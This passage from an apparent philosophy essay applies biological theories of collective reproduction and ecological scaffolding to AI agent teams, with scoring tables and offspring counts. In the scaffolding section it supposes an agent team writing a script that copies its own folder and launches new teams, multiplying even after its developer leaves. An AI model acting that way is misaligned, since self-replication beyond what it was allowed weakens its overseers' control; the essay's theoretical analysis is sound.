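| Sub-team | 1/2: its conversations start almost empty, but it works on its maker's files | 0: any agent that can create helpers can start one | 1/2: its members divide the work, but depend on the maker for tasks |
| Whole copy by an outside developer | 1: it starts from the published folder | 1/2: same as the file fork | 1/2: same design as the file fork |
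| Breeding by an algorithm | 1: it starts from one configuration file | 1: only that file passes on, and the agents cannot edit it | 1/2: the agents pass work to one another, but one model could fill every role |

Some of these scores are debatable. Helpers that report only to the planner would get 0 for integration, because they don't depend on one another. The integration scores are also almost all the same, because they describe a team's design more than how it formed.

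Template launches and breeding score highest on these marks, about level with the green alga *Volvox*. A template launch scores just as highly when a developer wrote the template from scratch, even though no earlier team is then the parent. The marks therefore help us judge how clearly a new collective has begun, but not which earlier team, if any, is its parent.

The germ line score for templates is also generous, because a template isn't part of any team launched from it. If a germ line has to be part of the collective, the score should be 0. The scores are high here because outside machinery keeps the master copy where running teams cannot alter it.

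High scores also mean less for software than for animals. A developer can give a team a perfect bottleneck score in a minute by deleting its old conversations and starting again from a short file. So a high score alone is not evidence that teams have been evolving as units.

### Biofilms and whether these are the right marks

The marks might also exclude real cases of reproduction. Ereshefsky and Pedroso (2013) tested Godfrey-Smith's account on biofilms, which are communities of microbes living in a slime they make themselves. Dental plaque, for example, can contain hundreds of species. They developed the case into a general objection in *Rethinking evolutionary individuality* (2015).

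Biofilms look organised. In plaque, the first bacteria to arrive stick to the tooth with adhesives they produce, and a later species forms a bridge to others that cannot attach by themselves. Bacteria detect chemical signals from their neighbours and change their behaviour when enough bacteria are present. Together they often resist antibiotics better than any could alone, and new biofilms tend to have the same abilities as older ones.

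Yet biofilms do badly on the marks of a collective reproducer. Most form when many cells come together, so they don't pass through a bottleneck. Biofilms don't set aside cells as a germ line, although some release specialised swimming cells. A new biofilm may also have dozens or hundreds of parents, and its species don't all descend from the same earlier biofilm.

Ereshefsky and Pedroso argue that biofilms get the benefits of a bottleneck in other ways. A new gene can spread through a biofilm because the bacteria pass genes directly to one another. An antibiotic that kills most of the cells leaves the survivors more alike, as a narrow founding stage would. They think any mechanism will do if it passes on the traits of the whole reliably enough for natural selection, just as animals have evolved tails, flippers and jet propulsion for swimming. They leave it open whether biofilms reproduce,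 but if biofilms evolve as units, then either some such units don't reproduce, or "reproduction" has to include some cases in which separate cells come together.

The philosopher Ellen Clarke disagrees in *Levels of selection in biofilms* (2016). She accepts that the microbes stick together, communicate and help one another, but rejects the claim that biofilms of several species are evolutionary individuals. She defends the usual view that selection acts mainly on the cells. When a cell leaves a biofilm and settles elsewhere, we can call it a seed that grows into an offspring biofilm or a migrant that founds a new community, and no observation distinguishes the two descriptions. Similarly, early plants on bare ground make it suitable for later ones, but ecologists don't conclude that they do so for the later plants' benefit or that a forest has a life cycle.

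Clarke's two descriptions also fit agent teams. If a stranger copies the tester's page into a new team, the page is a migrant, and if the stranger copies the whole folder, the folder is a seed. With teams, though, we can tell the two apart by asking Millikan's question: if the old team had used a different handover rule, would the new team use it too?

This is a test of inheritance, one of Lewontin's three requirements for evolving as a unit. Clarke and her opponents in the biofilm dispute all accept these requirements, which are variation, differences in success and inheritance, but they disagree about whether biofilms meet them. Salazar and Mitri, in *Can a microbial community become an evolutionary individual?*, agree with Clarke about the facts. They say that microbial communities do not reliably show heritable variation, which would explain why attempts to breed them have had limited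 success.

Suppose 20 invoice teams differ in how often their reviewers send work back, from 5% of the time to 40%, and someone wants to test whether this trait is heritable. They copy each team's folder, launch a new team from each copy and give all the new teams the same work. The trait is heritable if the new teams' rates are closer to their source teams' rates than to the other 19 teams' rates. Traits that depend on written rules would probably pass this test when whole folders are copied.

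Ereshefsky and Pedroso are right that a team can score low on the marks and still be offspring, since a merged team with five sources may have no clear bottleneck yet inherit its way of working. But Clarke's doubts also apply to agent teams, because being well organised doesn't show that a team inherited its organisation from an earlier team.

### When the surroundings make groups reproduce

Ecological scaffolding is a biological theory of how groups could start to reproduce with no machinery of their own. Andrew Black, Pierrick Bourrat and Paul Rainey proposed it in 2020, mainly to explain the origin of multicellular animals and plants. According to *Individuality Through Ecology* (Bourrat, Takacs and colleagues, 2024), natural selection among groups cannot explain how groups first came to reproduce, because such selection requires groups that already reproduce. Under the theory, the environment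 initially caused groups to reproduce.

In the 2020 model, cells live on separate patches of food. If they use up the food too soon, they all die. From time to time, single cells leave and settle on empty patches, and more settlers come from patches with more living cells. Cells cannot move between patches at any other time.

For example, suppose one cell settles each patch, each patch can feed 1,000 cells, and settlers leave after 12 hours. Cells that divide every hour pass 1,000 after ten hours, run out of food and die. Cells that divide every 90 minutes number 256 after 12 hours, so they are alive to send out settlers. The slow cells therefore win on patches, although they would lose to the fast ones in a well-mixed dish. Selection favours groups that don't exhaust their food, even though no cell has any ability to form a group.

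*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey 2023) describes a pond where bacteria form mats around separate reeds. When a mat collapses, cells from a neighbouring mat settle on the vacant reed and grow a similar mat. The spacing of the reeds keeps the mats apart, so mats come to have parents and offspring.

He also reports an experiment in which the experimenter takes the place of the pond. Sixty small wells each contained a mixture of red and green bacteria. Every two days, the experimenter chose the 30 wells closest to an equal mixture and used two samples from each to start new wells. The communities had offspring only because of these transfers. After 35 rounds, they still contained both colours. In a comparison group where the experimenter chose wells at random, the green bacteria grew faster and took over every well.

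Software provides much the same conditions for agent teams. Separate folders keep teams apart, as the reeds do for mats. A fork or an outside copy carries a team's pages to a new folder, and people copy some folders more than others. This uneven copying can favour restraint, as the patches of food do. For example, the coder's page might include an instruction to record every small step in the shared notes. This might help the coder, but if the notes become so long that the other agents miss important warnings, people will stop copying the folder and the coder's page will stop spreading.

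Whether imposed reproduction is enough to make a group an individual is disputed. Bourrat (2022), in *Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality by Endogenization of Scaffolded Properties*, separates three cases:

- A group is pseudo-Darwinian if it varies, inherits and competes only because an observer chose to draw a line around its members. All the agents that happen to start on a Tuesday would be such a group.
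- A group is Darwinian-like if something in its surroundings gives it these properties, as the reeds do for the mats.
- A group is Darwinian if mechanisms inside it produce the properties and give it some resilience when its surroundings change.

Agent teams made by copying folders are Darwinian-like. In earlier work that Bourrat discusses, Clarke allowed that stable outside mechanisms might be enough to make something an individual, at least in the early stages. Bourrat requires more, partly because of cases such as deer that gather in herds only because the grass grows in patches. Faster herds may escape predators and leave more herds like themselves, but he doesn't think this makes a herd an individual.

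Bourrat's test is to remove the scaffold. In the 2020 model, groups soon disappear if cells can move freely between patches. Bourrat built a computer simulation in which slow-growing cells are also sticky, so they tend to stay on their patch and keep newcomers out. He restricted movement between patches for the first 1,500 generations of cells, then lifted the restriction for the rest of the 30,000-generation run. Under some conditions the groups survived, because the cells' stickiness now limited movement between patches. Biologists call this change from an imposed property to an internal one endogenisation.

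To apply the same test to agent teams, we can ask what would happen if people stopped copying them. Today, almost no new teams would appear, except where a program such as EvoMAS makes them, and in that case the program is the scaffold. Copying would become partly internal if the teams took over some of the steps. Suppose the invoice team writes a script that copies the team's folder and launches a new team whenever the company opens a shop. The script is in the folder, so every new team gets it too. Invoice teams would then keep multiplying as the company opened shops, even if the developer left. A team whose script failed to copy the handover rules would leave offspring that worked badly, so there would be selection for better scripts.

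A scaffold can also come from the members themselves. Bourrat and colleagues suggest that waste might build up around cells until it traps them on a patch, and that the trapped cells might then evolve as a group. The script is similar, since the agents would have built the thing that copies them. *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* similarly suggests that one partner in a symbiosis might serve as the scaffold for the other.

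The invoice team would still need a provider's servers, an account and someone to pay the bills. Bourrat thinks individuality comes in degrees, and that a group has more of it the more changes it can withstand. The team with the script could survive losing its developer but not its account. If its pages worked well with several models, it could also survive losing one provider. It would still not be a collective reproducer in the strict sense, because its agents would not be simple reproducers, but it would be less scaffolded than any team in the table.

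### Persistence without descent

A system can also improve for years without having offspring. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes AI systems that collect information, are retrained and keep the improvements, but never reproduce. Rainey calls this "persistence without descent" and thinks today's large language models broadly fit the description.

Many agent teams fit it too. The invoice team that restarts every Monday from its saved files may be much better after a year, but it is still one team. The same is true of Meta-Team when each revised version replaces the one before, and of the supervisor's long series of teams for the graphics-chip program. No version in these series has more than one successor, though from outside they can look just like evolution, because later versions do better than earlier ones and keep many of their features.

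Rainey applies the distinction to businesses, which vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. He thinks AI could change this. If a portable AI system held all of a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions, people could copy it into new settings, where it could recruit new staff. The new organisations would be descendants that resemble their parents. Something similar happens when a stranger copies the whole invoice folder, except that the invoice team needs no human recruits.

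The 2026 paper also helps with the literal argument, because it requires variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction at the level of the whole, but doesn't require the copied system to have its own reproductive machinery. Rainey similarly says in his 2023 paper that AI devices do not reproduce by themselves, but people can make them reproduce by copying the contents of a parent's device to a child's.

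Persistence and descent can occur together. The invoice team might keep improving for years while other people fork it, just as an oak keeps growing while it drops acorns. Improvements the team makes after a fork are part of its own persistence, and the fork inherits only the earlier ones unless somebody merges the later changes.

### One configuration, counted six ways

Suppose the invoice team has worked for a month and changed some of its own pages. Then the following happens:

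- The developer forks the team's folder three times and launches a team from each fork. One is a trial team, which improves the tester's page. The developer merges the improvement into the original folder and deletes the fork.
- The developer launches 40 teams from a template, one for each of 40 shops. Each creates two sub-teams, which report their results and dissolve.
- An outside developer copies the whole folder and launches a team from it.
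- Another outside developer copies only the tester's page and builds a new team around it.

That makes 125 new groups of agents. The number of offspring the invoice team has depends on the rule:

| Rule for counting | Forks | Template launches | Sub-teams | Whole copy | Partial copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every new group of agents counts | 3 | 40 | 80 | 1 | 1 | 125 |
| The new group scores at least 1/2 on all three marks | 3 | 40 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 45 |
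| The new team inherits its organisation, and the template is the invoice team's saved folder | 3 | 40 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 44 |
| The new team inherits its organisation, but the developer wrote the template before the invoice team existed | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| The new team inherits its organisation and starts a lasting line that can pass on its own changes | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Only strict collective reproducers have offspring, or parents must contribute matter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

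The third and fourth rows use the rule that best fits the earlier cases. A new team is the invoice team's offspring if it has its own conversations and files, was made by a process that can increase the number of teams, and would have organised its work differently if the invoice team had. The two rows differ only in where the template came from. If the developer wrote it before the invoice team existed, the 40 shop teams are the invoice team's siblings.

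The trial team counts under this rule even though its fork no longer exists, because a parent can outlive its offspring. The fifth row includes only lasting lines of descent, so it excludes the trial team. It also excludes the shop teams, because they cannot change the template and nobody has copied their folders.

The partial copy reaches the second row because the marks depend on the new team's features, regardless of where they came from. The new team started from a short written text, had a folder that could be used to found other teams, and divided its labour sensibly, but only its tester came from the invoice team.

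The third and fourth rows are the same whether we call the invoice team a scaffolded reproducer, a scaffolded collective or something in between. The label changes the number only if we assume that just strict collective reproducers can have offspring, and that assumption would also mean that viruses have no offspring.

Counting agents gives a different result. If each team has four members and each sub-team three, there are 45 × 4 + 80 × 3 = 420 new agents, more than half of them in sub-teams that left no lasting team. If all 80 sub-teams had instead become standing teams with rules copied from their makers, they would be offspring of the shop teams, not of the invoice team. With the saved folder as the template, the invoice team would still have 44 offspring, but 124 descendants.
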